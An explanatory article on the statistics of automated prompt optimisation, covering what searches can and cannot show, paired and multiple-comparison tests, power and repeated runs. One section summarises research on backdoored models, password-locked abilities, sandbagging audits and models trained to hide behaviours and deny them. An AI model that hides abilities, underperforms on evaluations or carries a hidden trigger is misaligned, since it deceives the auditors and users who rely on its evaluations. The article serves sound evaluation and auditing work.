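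In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) made ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and had a model rate the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average ratings tended to have lower standard deviations across their wordings, and a straight line explained 70% of the variation. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because one failed variant lowers the average and raises the standard deviation. Ten responses rated 90 and one rated 35 have an average of 85 and a standard deviation of about 16, while eleven rated 90 have a standard deviation of zero. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a prompt chosen for its high score will also be robust to rewording.

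### What a search can establish alone

A search can prove that an effect exists if the researcher tests the winning prompt on new questions. Showing how common or typical the effect is requires a random sample of prompts.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Some prompt makes the model choose option A on 99% of questions | The found prompt, tested on new questions |
| Accuracy can differ by at least nine points between prompts | The found prompt and one other, tested on the same new questions |
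| One rewording in 20 has this effect | A random sample from a stated population |
| Most rewordings change accuracy by less than two points | A random sample, with enough questions per prompt to measure two points |
| One model is more sensitive than another | The same sampled prompts, questions and scoring for both models |

A sample of a few hundred prompts can be enough. If 10 of 200 random prompts produce the effect, its true frequency is probably between about 3% and 9%. If none of 300 random prompts does as well as the found one, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts in the population sampled do, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The found prompt is then a rare exception. If half the sample does as well, the found prompt only shows how the model normally behaves.

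It is especially risky to compare models by the size of the effects that searches find, because those effects also depend on how well the prompt generator suits each model. For example, Qwen3.5-27B's gain from spurious prompts on GSM8K disappeared when a much smaller model wrote the prompts, although Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to wording had not changed.

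## What can a search miss?

Failing to find an effective prompt is only weak evidence that none exists. The generator may never have produced one, or may have produced something close that the score didn't reward. Some behaviours also appear only on inputs that nobody thought to test.

### The chance of missing a rare prompt

Suppose a generator writes an effective prompt with probability *q* on each independent try. The chance that *n* tries all miss is

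$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^n$$

If each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*q*) of being effective, a search that tries 1,000 candidates will fail with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90, even though an effective prompt exists and the generator can write it.

| Chance per try | 96 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 38% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
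| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Batorski and colleagues tried 96 candidates in their search for spurious prompts. A search needs about 30,000 candidates to have a 95% chance of finding a prompt that turns up once in 10,000 tries. Testing each candidate on 100 questions would take about three million calls.

A failed search should therefore change a researcher's mind very little. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that no effective prompt exists and that one exists with a *q* of 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 misses, they should still give the second possibility a 47.5% probability. A researcher can also be 95% confident after 1,000 misses that *q* is below 0.3%, but this limit applies only to this generator with these instructions.

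A search can also try an effective prompt and then discard it because of a noisy score. If the search keeps an effective prompt with probability *r*, the chance of missing becomes (1 − *qr*)ⁿ. When *r* is one half, the 90% chance of missing in the example rises to 95%.

These formulas describe blind generation. In a guided search, *q* changes with feedback. For example, it can rise when the feedback gives the generator the names of queues that its prompt left out, or fall when a list of near-copies leads the generator to write more of them.

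### Prompts the generator never writes

The harder problem is that *q* may be zero. GrIPS, for instance, can't add a rule that its starting instruction lacks, however long it runs. A language model can produce almost any text, but most texts are too improbable to appear in practice. AutoPrompt added a string of five odd words, starting "atmosphere alot", to film reviews. If a generator gave each word a generous probability of one in a thousand, it would write that string once in 10¹⁵ tries on average. A generator that samples only from its most likely tokens would never write it.

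*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the same point about tests of AI systems in general. Searches without access to a model's internals tend to produce natural language, so they will probably miss the strings that gradient-based searches often find, which look like nonsense to people.

When *q* is zero, more tries don't help, but a different source of prompts can. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Three additional ways of drawing text from the model did not help, with success rates of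 34.5% to 35.0%. When a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the same three techniques, the rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

The helper also ran many prompts at once, so some of the improvement may come from the number of prompts rather than their variety. The improvement was mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were much smaller on models trained with example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

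### Bad starting prompts

A starting prompt can contain a fault that the generator never identifies. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports one in GEPA's official starting prompt for GSM8K. The prompt asks for a JSON object with the final answer in a field before the working, so the model has to give its answer before working it out.

With this prompt, Qwen3-4B solved 23.8% of the test problems. GEPA then searched for a better prompt and returned one that solved 13.5%. Swapping the two fields by hand gave 85.6%. GEPA returns the candidate that scores best on validation questions, so its prompt presumably scored at least as well as the original on those.

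GEPA's generator received the failed answers in full, but attributed them to faulty reasoning, unclear instructions or formatting. Neither Qwen3-8B nor GPT-4o-mini, when used as the generator, proposed changing the order of the fields. The closest rewrite told the model to explain its reasoning before giving the final answer, but left the fields as they were.

Liu and colleagues built a different optimiser, VISTA, to get out of such traps. In each round, one model proposes three possible causes of the failure, mostly from a list that the researchers wrote by hand, and another model writes a new prompt for each cause. VISTA tests all three prompts on the same small batch and keeps the best if it improves on the current prompt. In about one round in five, it does a random restart instead. It discards the current prompt, runs the target model with a blank prompt, and builds a new prompt around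 the output.

VISTA reached 87.6% from the faulty start. To find out why, Liu and colleagues added its parts to GEPA one at a time:

| Version | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| GEPA | 13.5% |
| With random restarts | 15.7% |
| With three rewrites tested side by side as well | 20.2% |
| With the hand-written list of causes as well | 80.0% |

The restarts helped only slightly, and removing them from the finished optimiser lowered accuracy by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from the list of causes. That list explicitly covers faults in a prompt's structure, so the researchers had already given VISTA the right kind of explanation. When VISTA had to generate every cause itself, accuracy was 23.0%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the range of ideas was the main limit on the search, but weak evidence that VISTA would find a fault its designers hadn't anticipated.

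Liu and colleagues describe the problem using the same kind of probability as above. If a generator identifies the true cause with probability α in each round, it takes 1/α rounds on average, and this number grows without limit as α approaches zero.

Some searches recover from a bad starting prompt. In *ESPO* (2026), with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target model, GEPA averaged 96.6% on GSM8K over three runs from a weak starting prompt, almost the same as its 96.8% from a strong one. Four other approaches in that comparison scored between 33% and 37% from the weak prompt and about 89% from the strong one. The model and the starting prompt both differ from those in the VISTA experiment, so it isn't clear which difference let GEPA recover.

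With too few training questions, a search can also end with a much worse prompt than it started with. On a harder version of GSM8K with 30 training questions, *MAGE* reports that the starting prompt scored 62.4% on the test. OPRO returned that prompt unchanged in every run. GEPA's prompts scored 34.0%, apparently because a cluster of similar failures led it to prompts with a narrow strategy that didn't work on other questions.

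### Scores that stay flat

A search can improve a prompt step by step only if partial progress raises the score. Suppose an effective prompt needs two particular instructions, and each appears independently in one candidate in 100. If either instruction raises the score by itself, the search can keep whichever it finds first and then look for the other, which takes about 50 + 100 = 150 candidates. If the score rises only when both are present, the search has to find them in the same candidate, which takes about 10,000 candidates.

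The GSM8K experiment shows how this happens. Advice to work step by step helps only if the model can write its working before its answer, so the advice looks worthless until someone fixes the field order. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, accuracy stayed between 12% and 15% through four rewrites that gave such advice.

Flat scores are more common when a searcher can see only the model's outputs. This is why JevOut's guided search succeeded more often with option probabilities than with the chosen option alone. A searcher can partly compensate for the missing information by giving partial credit.

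### When the score or the labels miss the behaviour

A search finds only prompts that score well by its own measure. For example, under a tight output cap like Han and Kim's, a search may discard a prompt that brings out excellent reasoning.

In another case, *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studied the task of judging whether a passage of evidence supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, prompted to act as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, argued for two rounds, and a fixed rule turned their votes into a verdict. Ji used a search modelled on GEPA to rewrite the three prompts, then tested the original set and seven alternatives on 120 new questions.

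Accuracy was 53.3% with the original prompts and 59.2% with the best alternative. The answers to 49 questions were wrong under all eight prompt sets. These were all the questions the best set got wrong, because no other set solved a question that it missed. If the errors of the eight sets had been independent, fewer than one question would be expected to fail under all of them.

This could mean that no prompt would solve those questions. The three copies used the same model and evidence, and no prompt could change the rule for combining their votes. It could also mean that the eight sets were too alike, since they all came from the same starting point and the same kind of search. Ji accepts that the result doesn't rule out better prompts.

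Ji's score counted abstentions as wrong answers, which also limited what the search could find. The best alternative correctly answered seven questions that the original panel had abstained on, and got no questions wrong that the panel had got right. It scored higher by answering more often, without showing any new ability to check evidence. Many users would prefer a prompt that made the panel abstain only where it would otherwise have been wrong, but that prompt would have left the score unchanged.

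A researcher learns more from a failed search when they can identify what is blocking it. In *FAPO* (2026), an automated optimiser sorted its failures on HotpotQA by cause. After two rounds, it traced the remaining failures to retrieval, meaning the system hadn't fetched the passages it needed. Rewording the prompt used to generate the final answer can't supply a missing passage, so trying more rewordings was unlikely to help.

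Searches also need labelled questions, and a small set can hide large differences between prompts. Two of Ji's alternatives tied on the 24 questions used during the search, with 16 correct answers each, but were 8.3 percentage points apart on 120 new questions. Rare behaviour may not appear in the set. If a behaviour occurs on 1% of inputs, a random set of 30 questions will contain no example of it 74% of the time. For some tasks, no labels exist because nobody can tell which answers are right.

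### Behaviour tied to one input

Some behaviour is far rarer than 1%. A model's maker can make it rare on purpose by planting a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes the model's output when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a backdoor can escape every efficient test that relies on outputs.

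Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, but has built in a way to get any loan approved by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount. The trigger is a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Writing *h* for the original classifier, with outputs of +1 and −1, the altered one behaves like this:

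$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} -h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ carries a valid signature}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Let *T* be any efficient test that can query both classifiers as it likes. The guarantee is that

$$\Pr\big[T \text{ finds an } x \text{ with } \tilde{h}(x) \neq h(x)\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

where λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. To get a sense of the scale, suppose a tester had to guess a 128-bit code. A trillion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷. And this tester has the original model for comparison, which a real one usually wouldn't.

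The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, as cryptographers generally believe. It also assumes that someone planted the backdoor deliberately, and that the tester lacks the key and has a realistic amount of computing time, which formally means time that grows no faster than a polynomial in λ. The theorem covers classifiers, and the trigger is in the input, not in an instruction that applies to every question. The theorem isn't evidence that ordinary models contain behaviour hidden this well, but it does rule out any general guarantee that enough output-only testing will reveal everything a model can do.

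Access to the weights doesn't always reveal a backdoor. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect even with the full weights and training data, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard. They showed that signature-based backdoors can also survive a few more steps of training.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since shown that an attacker who can only plant labelled examples in the training data gets no such protection. If training on labelled examples can install a trigger rule, then the rule can be learned from labelled examples. A defender who has the weights and as many examples as the attacker used can therefore recover the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

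Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard. The result doesn't apply to the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, because those don't depend on poisoned labels. It also covers only recovering the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs the model's weights, which a searcher with output-only access doesn't have.

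### Abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers have also deliberately hidden abilities in models to test what brings them out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

Under one definition, a model has an ability if it shows that ability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not. This definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt nobody has found might bring it out.

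Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the abilities by further training, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on demonstrations from one subject often restored performance on other subjects, even when those had different passwords.

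Training with rewards for correct answers and no demonstrations often worked for code, but did poorly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at those problems. The locked model produced too few correct answers to reward, so the score stayed flat, which also stops a prompt search.

These experiments don't measure how well prompt searches work. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models poorly suited to testing prompting methods, because they made no special effort to build locks that resist clever prompts.

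Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder test that included prompting. Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find out which ones, and mostly tried different prompts and looked for unexpected jumps in accuracy. In 160 hours of work without training the models, it classified only one of the five correctly.

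Many prompts, including apparently random ones unrelated to the task, raised the scores of honest models at least as much as those of the underperforming ones. So neither a jump in accuracy under an odd prompt nor the lack of one is good evidence about whether a model has a hidden ability.

When the team could train the models, training on one correct demonstration from the relevant task restored full performance in both underperforming models. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so even this method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The team ran out of time to apply it everywhere and made two correct classifications out of five.

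### Would more access help?

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions it can't guarantee that there are none. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. Auditors can't tell from outputs whether a response came from the model itself or a filter around it. White-box access would let them look for failures in other ways, and documentation and training data would help them decide where to look.

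A finite number of queries can't rule out every failure, but if a random sample of inputs produces none, an auditor can still estimate an upper limit on how often failures occur. That limit is useful for judging everyday reliability, though it gives no protection against someone who chooses the input deliberately, like a loan applicant with the secret key.

Outside evaluators often have only a model's outputs to work with. Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that publicly known outside audits of leading private models had relied mainly on this kind of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum an informative audit requires. Output-only tests work on any kind of model, show how the system would behave in use, and carry fewer risks than stronger access. The paper doesn't argue against giving auditors more access, and it leaves open when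 they need it.

Wider access helps only if auditors have tools that use it well. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that read or altered a model's internal activations did worse overall than varied prompts. These tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped most. One tool, meant to push a model towards honesty, lowered the success rate over all the models from 35.5% to 22.3%. In the sandbagging game, a detector trained on internal activations correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but it also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust it enough to act on its results.

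Fine-tuning made a clearer difference in that game, and auditors can fine-tune a model without receiving a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its interface. They propose that auditors run their other tools on the developer's servers through similar interfaces, or visit a secure site under confidentiality agreements like those financial auditors sign.

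## How should a claimed result be tested?

A prompt found by search may seem better only by chance. Even if it really is better, the search may not have been needed to find it. An invented example shows how to check both possibilities.

### A paired test

Suppose a company tests two prompts on 200 questions that the search never used. The original prompt gets 120 right and the prompt found by the search gets 132. Their answers overlap like this:

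| | Searched prompt right | Searched prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original prompt right** | 110 | 10 |
| **Original prompt wrong** | 22 | 58 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 32 questions on which the prompts differ, each equally likely to be a gain or a loss if the prompts are equally good. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=22}^{32}\binom{32}{k}\frac{1}{2^{32}} \approx 0.050$$

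Two equally good prompts would therefore differ this much about one time in 20. The estimated gain is 6 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 11.5, so the true gain could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. An unpaired test, which ignores that both prompts answered the same questions, gives a p-value of 0.21. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts on the same documents, rejects the unpaired test as invalid and less powerful for this kind of data.

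The McNemar test also assumes that the questions are independent. Several questions about one passage tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The usual remedy is to resample whole passages instead of single questions. Repeated answers to the same question also need to be resampled as a group.

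*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer result. On 250 mathematics problems, GEPA's prompt raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4%. It corrected 22 wrong answers, as in the invented example, but made only three right answers wrong. The paper's paired test gave a p-value of 0.0002.

### Adding the baselines

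The company now blindly generates as many prompts as the search tried and picks the one that does best on the same validation questions. With that prompt, the model gets 129 of the 200 test questions right. A colleague also writes a direct instruction, and with it the model gets 134 right.

A three-question lead can't be statistically significant, whichever questions each prompt got right. Even if the searched prompt gained three questions and lost none, the p-value would be 0.25. For the direct instruction's two-question lead, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5.

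The searched prompt is still probably better than the original. But blind generation achieved nine of the 12 extra correct answers without feedback, so the company has no good evidence that feedback helped. It also has no reason to prefer the searched prompt to the direct instruction, which required no search.

These results don't show that the three new prompts are equally good. If the searched prompt and the blind one differ on 29 questions, the 95% interval for the searched prompt's lead runs from about −4 to +7 points. To claim that two prompts are equivalent, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as two points, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests. It also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the method doesn't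 find differences where none exist.

### Correcting for several comparisons

The company has now compared the searched prompt with three others. The more comparisons it makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. With three comparisons, a smallest p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.15. If the company had named the comparison with the original prompt as its only main test before seeing any results, it could report the uncorrected 0.05.

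The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared the published MMLU scores of nine models. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. When Giummarra and colleagues corrected for eight tests, the p-value for SkillOpt's gain of 3.6 points on the mathematics problems rose from 0.046 to 0.185.

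A search also compares many prompts on its validation set. To estimate how large a validation gain luck alone could produce, Giummarra and colleagues took the difference between the winning and starting prompts' scores on each question and subtracted the average difference. They then randomly flipped the signs of the results to simulate as many candidates as the search had tested, and kept the best one.

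With DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, GEPA fully validated nine candidates. In the simulation, luck alone typically produced a gain of 2.6 points, twice GEPA's reported gain of 1.3, and GEPA's prompt scored 0.8 points lower than the original on the test set. On mathematics, GEPA's validation gain was 6.0 points. Luck produced a gain above 4.9 points in only 5% of simulations, and most of GEPA's gain carried over to the test set. The simulation is only a rough guide because it treats candidates as independent, while those in a real search are related.

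### How many questions are enough?

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a real difference. In the example, if the true gain were exactly six points, a test with 200 questions would detect it only about half the time. The number of questions needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the true difference and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single question. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the squared term is 7.85. Detecting the six-point gain would take about 340 questions. Detecting a true lead of 1.5 points over blind generation would take about 5,000.

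Collecting several answers to each question can help too. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that random variation in their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers therefore often makes a test much more sensitive, but it won't help if the model nearly always gives the same answer.

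### Repeating the search

Testing one prompt on more questions gives a better estimate of that prompt's accuracy, but it doesn't show what the search would find if someone ran it again. Testing a claim about the method requires repeating the whole search.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed that a single run can mislead. For each of seven text-labelling tasks, they trained the same neural network 100,000 times, changing only the random numbers. They then compared pairs of the trained networks as if two different methods had produced them. Since the methods were identical, a suitable test should have given a significant difference in about 5% of comparisons. With the test they used, the rate was 11% to 34%. When they kept the best of 50 networks on each side, chosen on separate data, the rate was still 9% to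 29%.

A significance test can correctly detect a difference in accuracy between two networks, but this doesn't show that their training methods differ, because two networks trained by the same method can also differ in accuracy. Two runs of one prompt search can likewise return prompts of different quality.

Suppose a researcher runs a search *R* times and tests every winner on the same *n* questions. The variance of the average gain is

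$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{rq}^2}{Rn}$$

Here τ² measures how much the true gain varies between runs, and σ<sub>q</sub>² measures how much the average gain varies between questions. The last term covers the remaining variation. Adding questions shrinks the second and third terms but not the first, and estimating τ requires more than one run.

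The company now runs the search and blind generation five times each, with these results:

| Method | Correct answers out of 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 132, 127, 135, 124, 130 | 129.6 |
| Blind generation | 129, 126, 131, 128, 125 | 127.8 |

To bootstrap over runs, a program draws five search results at random from the five in the table, allowing repeats, and does the same for blind generation. It records the difference between the two averages, then repeats the whole procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences run from about −2 to +6 questions, so the data are consistent with no advantage for the search. This interval reflects only the variation between runs on the same 200 questions. To include variation between questions, the program would also have to resample the questions.

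Bootstrap intervals from a few runs tend to be too narrow. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) confirmed this for sets of three runs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, by repeatedly drawing small samples from 200 runs of one algorithm. For the ten results in the table, a *t*-test that allows for unequal variances gives a wider interval, from about −3.5 to +7 questions.

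If the search's true lead were 1.8 questions, as observed, the company would need about 60 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few researchers could do that many, but five runs can still reveal a large difference. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs for both kinds of test.

Each run needs a new random seed and new output from the generator. Acharya and colleagues point out that their seed controls which questions the search draws and in what order, but not the models' random choices, so the spread between their runs includes variation from both. In *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation*, Nipun et al. (2026) ran their optimiser and three reduced versions of it with ten seeds each, then compared them using paired tests over the seeds with Holm's correction.

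Testing the starting prompt several times is also worthwhile, because its score can vary between tests. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) did this for a starting skill, a file of instructions for an agent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the scores from three tests of the same file differed by 4.0 to 8.4 points, depending on the benchmark. For seven of the nine optimised skills, the difference from the starting skill's score was smaller than that.

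### Prompts, methods and models

The right test depends on what the claim is about:

| Claim | What to repeat | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt is better for this model and task | Questions | The other prompts someone might use, with a paired test |
| This method finds better prompts | Complete search runs, on several tasks if the claim is general | Blind generation and other methods, with equal budgets |
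| This prompt also works on other models | Models | The same prompts on models the search didn't use |
| This model is sensitive to wording | Prompts drawn at random | The spread of their scores, after allowing for noise |

The first row is enough for the company, which only needs a prompt that works, but someone proposing a new optimiser needs the second. Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA helped on mathematics, but noted that they couldn't tell how stable the method is from one run per model.

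### Deciding the test in advance

Preregistration should fix the score and the data split as well as the hypothesis and the statistical tests. In the worked example, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.0501, while a common approximation to it gives 0.034. Both are standard, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the results could report a borderline finding as significant.

A preregistered study can still have a faulty design, as Han and Kim's did with its output cap. Researchers can also run unplanned tests, like the one that exposed this fault, if they label them exploratory.

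### A deep-research agent

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to rewrite two prompts for a GPT-5.4 agent that searches a collection of articles and writes reports with citations. Language models scored the citations from 0 to 1, and a report with a wrong answer scored zero.

The generator could copy answers from the training questions into the prompt. To stop this from inflating the test score, Lumer and colleagues put all the questions from each source article in the same set. The training and validation sets each had 24 questions on 12 topics, and the test set had 500 questions on 254 other topics.

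The score rose by 0.202 on the validation set (from 0.672 to 0.874) but by only 0.079 on the test set (from 0.702 to 0.781), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107 for the test gain. Reporting only the validation gain would have made the improvement look 2.6 times as large. The interval treats all 500 questions as independent, although there were about two per topic. Allowing for dependence between questions on the same topic might widen the interval by up to about 40%, but it would still exclude zero.

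Two more searches then produced gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the same test set. If each search run counts as one observation, the average gain across all three is 0.107, with a *t*-interval from about 0.04 to 0.17. This is good evidence that the method reliably improves this agent, though three runs leave the size of the gain uncertain.

In the first search, copied answers and related notes made up 52% of one winning prompt and 39% of the other. Lumer and colleagues tested whether this material explained the high validation score. The optimised prompts gained 0.090 on the 24 training questions, about the same as on new topics, and the share of correct answers didn't change. They conclude that the copied answers were useless and that selection on a small, noisy validation set caused most of the gap. The unchanged share of correct answers supports this. The score comparison is weaker evidence,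 because the gain on 24 questions is uncertain by roughly 0.13 either way.

They also removed the copied answers and kept the general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. On 100 test questions, this version gained 0.047 over the original prompts, compared with 0.083 for the full prompts, but its score didn't differ significantly from either. They call it a hand-written baseline, but its rules came from the search, so it doesn't show that a person would have thought of those rules unaided. Their controls don't include blind generation either, so it remains unclear how much the search itself contributed.

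### Gains that disappeared on clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that check AI-written medical notes for missing facts. In August 2026, the researchers used GEPA to improve the prompts of two such checkers. Before the search, they divided the consultations into 45 for learning, 20 for accepting or rejecting candidate prompts, and 47 for a final test.

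The score was the share of note pairs in which the checker rated the note with a missing fact below the complete version, counting ties as half. The table shows the change in score from the starting prompt to the winning prompt.

| Checker | 20 consultations used for selection | 47 held-out consultations | 95% interval for the held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks one fact at a time | +5.2 points | −2.3 points | −7.4 to +2.7 |
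| Judges the whole note | +7.3 points | +0.4 points | −12.6 to +13.3 |

Neither gain was statistically significant, even on the 20 consultations. For the first checker, the winning prompt did better on eight pairs and worse on three (p = 0.23), and the held-out test makes a gain of more than about 2.7 points unlikely. For the second checker, the interval is so wide that the original 7.3-point gain could still be real. The second checker also gave one rating per note during the search but eight in the final test, so its search and test results aren't fully comparable.

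Fox and colleagues ran the second checker's starting prompt three times on the held-out notes. It scored 62.2%, 64.9% and 53.1%, so a difference of a few points between single runs is weak evidence that one prompt is better than another.

The searches may also have missed better prompts because of their settings. During the searches, the checkers ran without extended reasoning and could write at most 1,024 tokens. A prompt from an earlier search told the model to list the facts in the consultation and then check each one. It scored 54.6% on the held-out notes under those settings and 66.9% when Fox and colleagues gave the model room to reason. They didn't repeat the searches with that extra room.

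### A checklist

1. **Fix the score and the output cap.** Decide how the program will extract answers, and read some responses to make sure they finish.
2. **Measure the baselines first.** Run the starting prompt several times to see how much its score varies, and write a good direct instruction before seeing what the search finds.
3. **Match the budgets.** Agrawal and colleagues recorded how many rollouts MIPROv2 used on each benchmark and gave GEPA the same limit, which kept the two within about 10%. Blind generation needs an equal budget too.
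4. **Open the test set once.** Choose the final prompt before looking at its test score. If that score leads to another revision, test the new version on new questions.
5. **Check transfer.** Use topics that the search never saw, and other models if the claim extends to them.
6. **Publish the prompts and the failed runs.** Include rejected candidates and searches that returned the starting prompt, so that readers can count how many attempts the reported result took.
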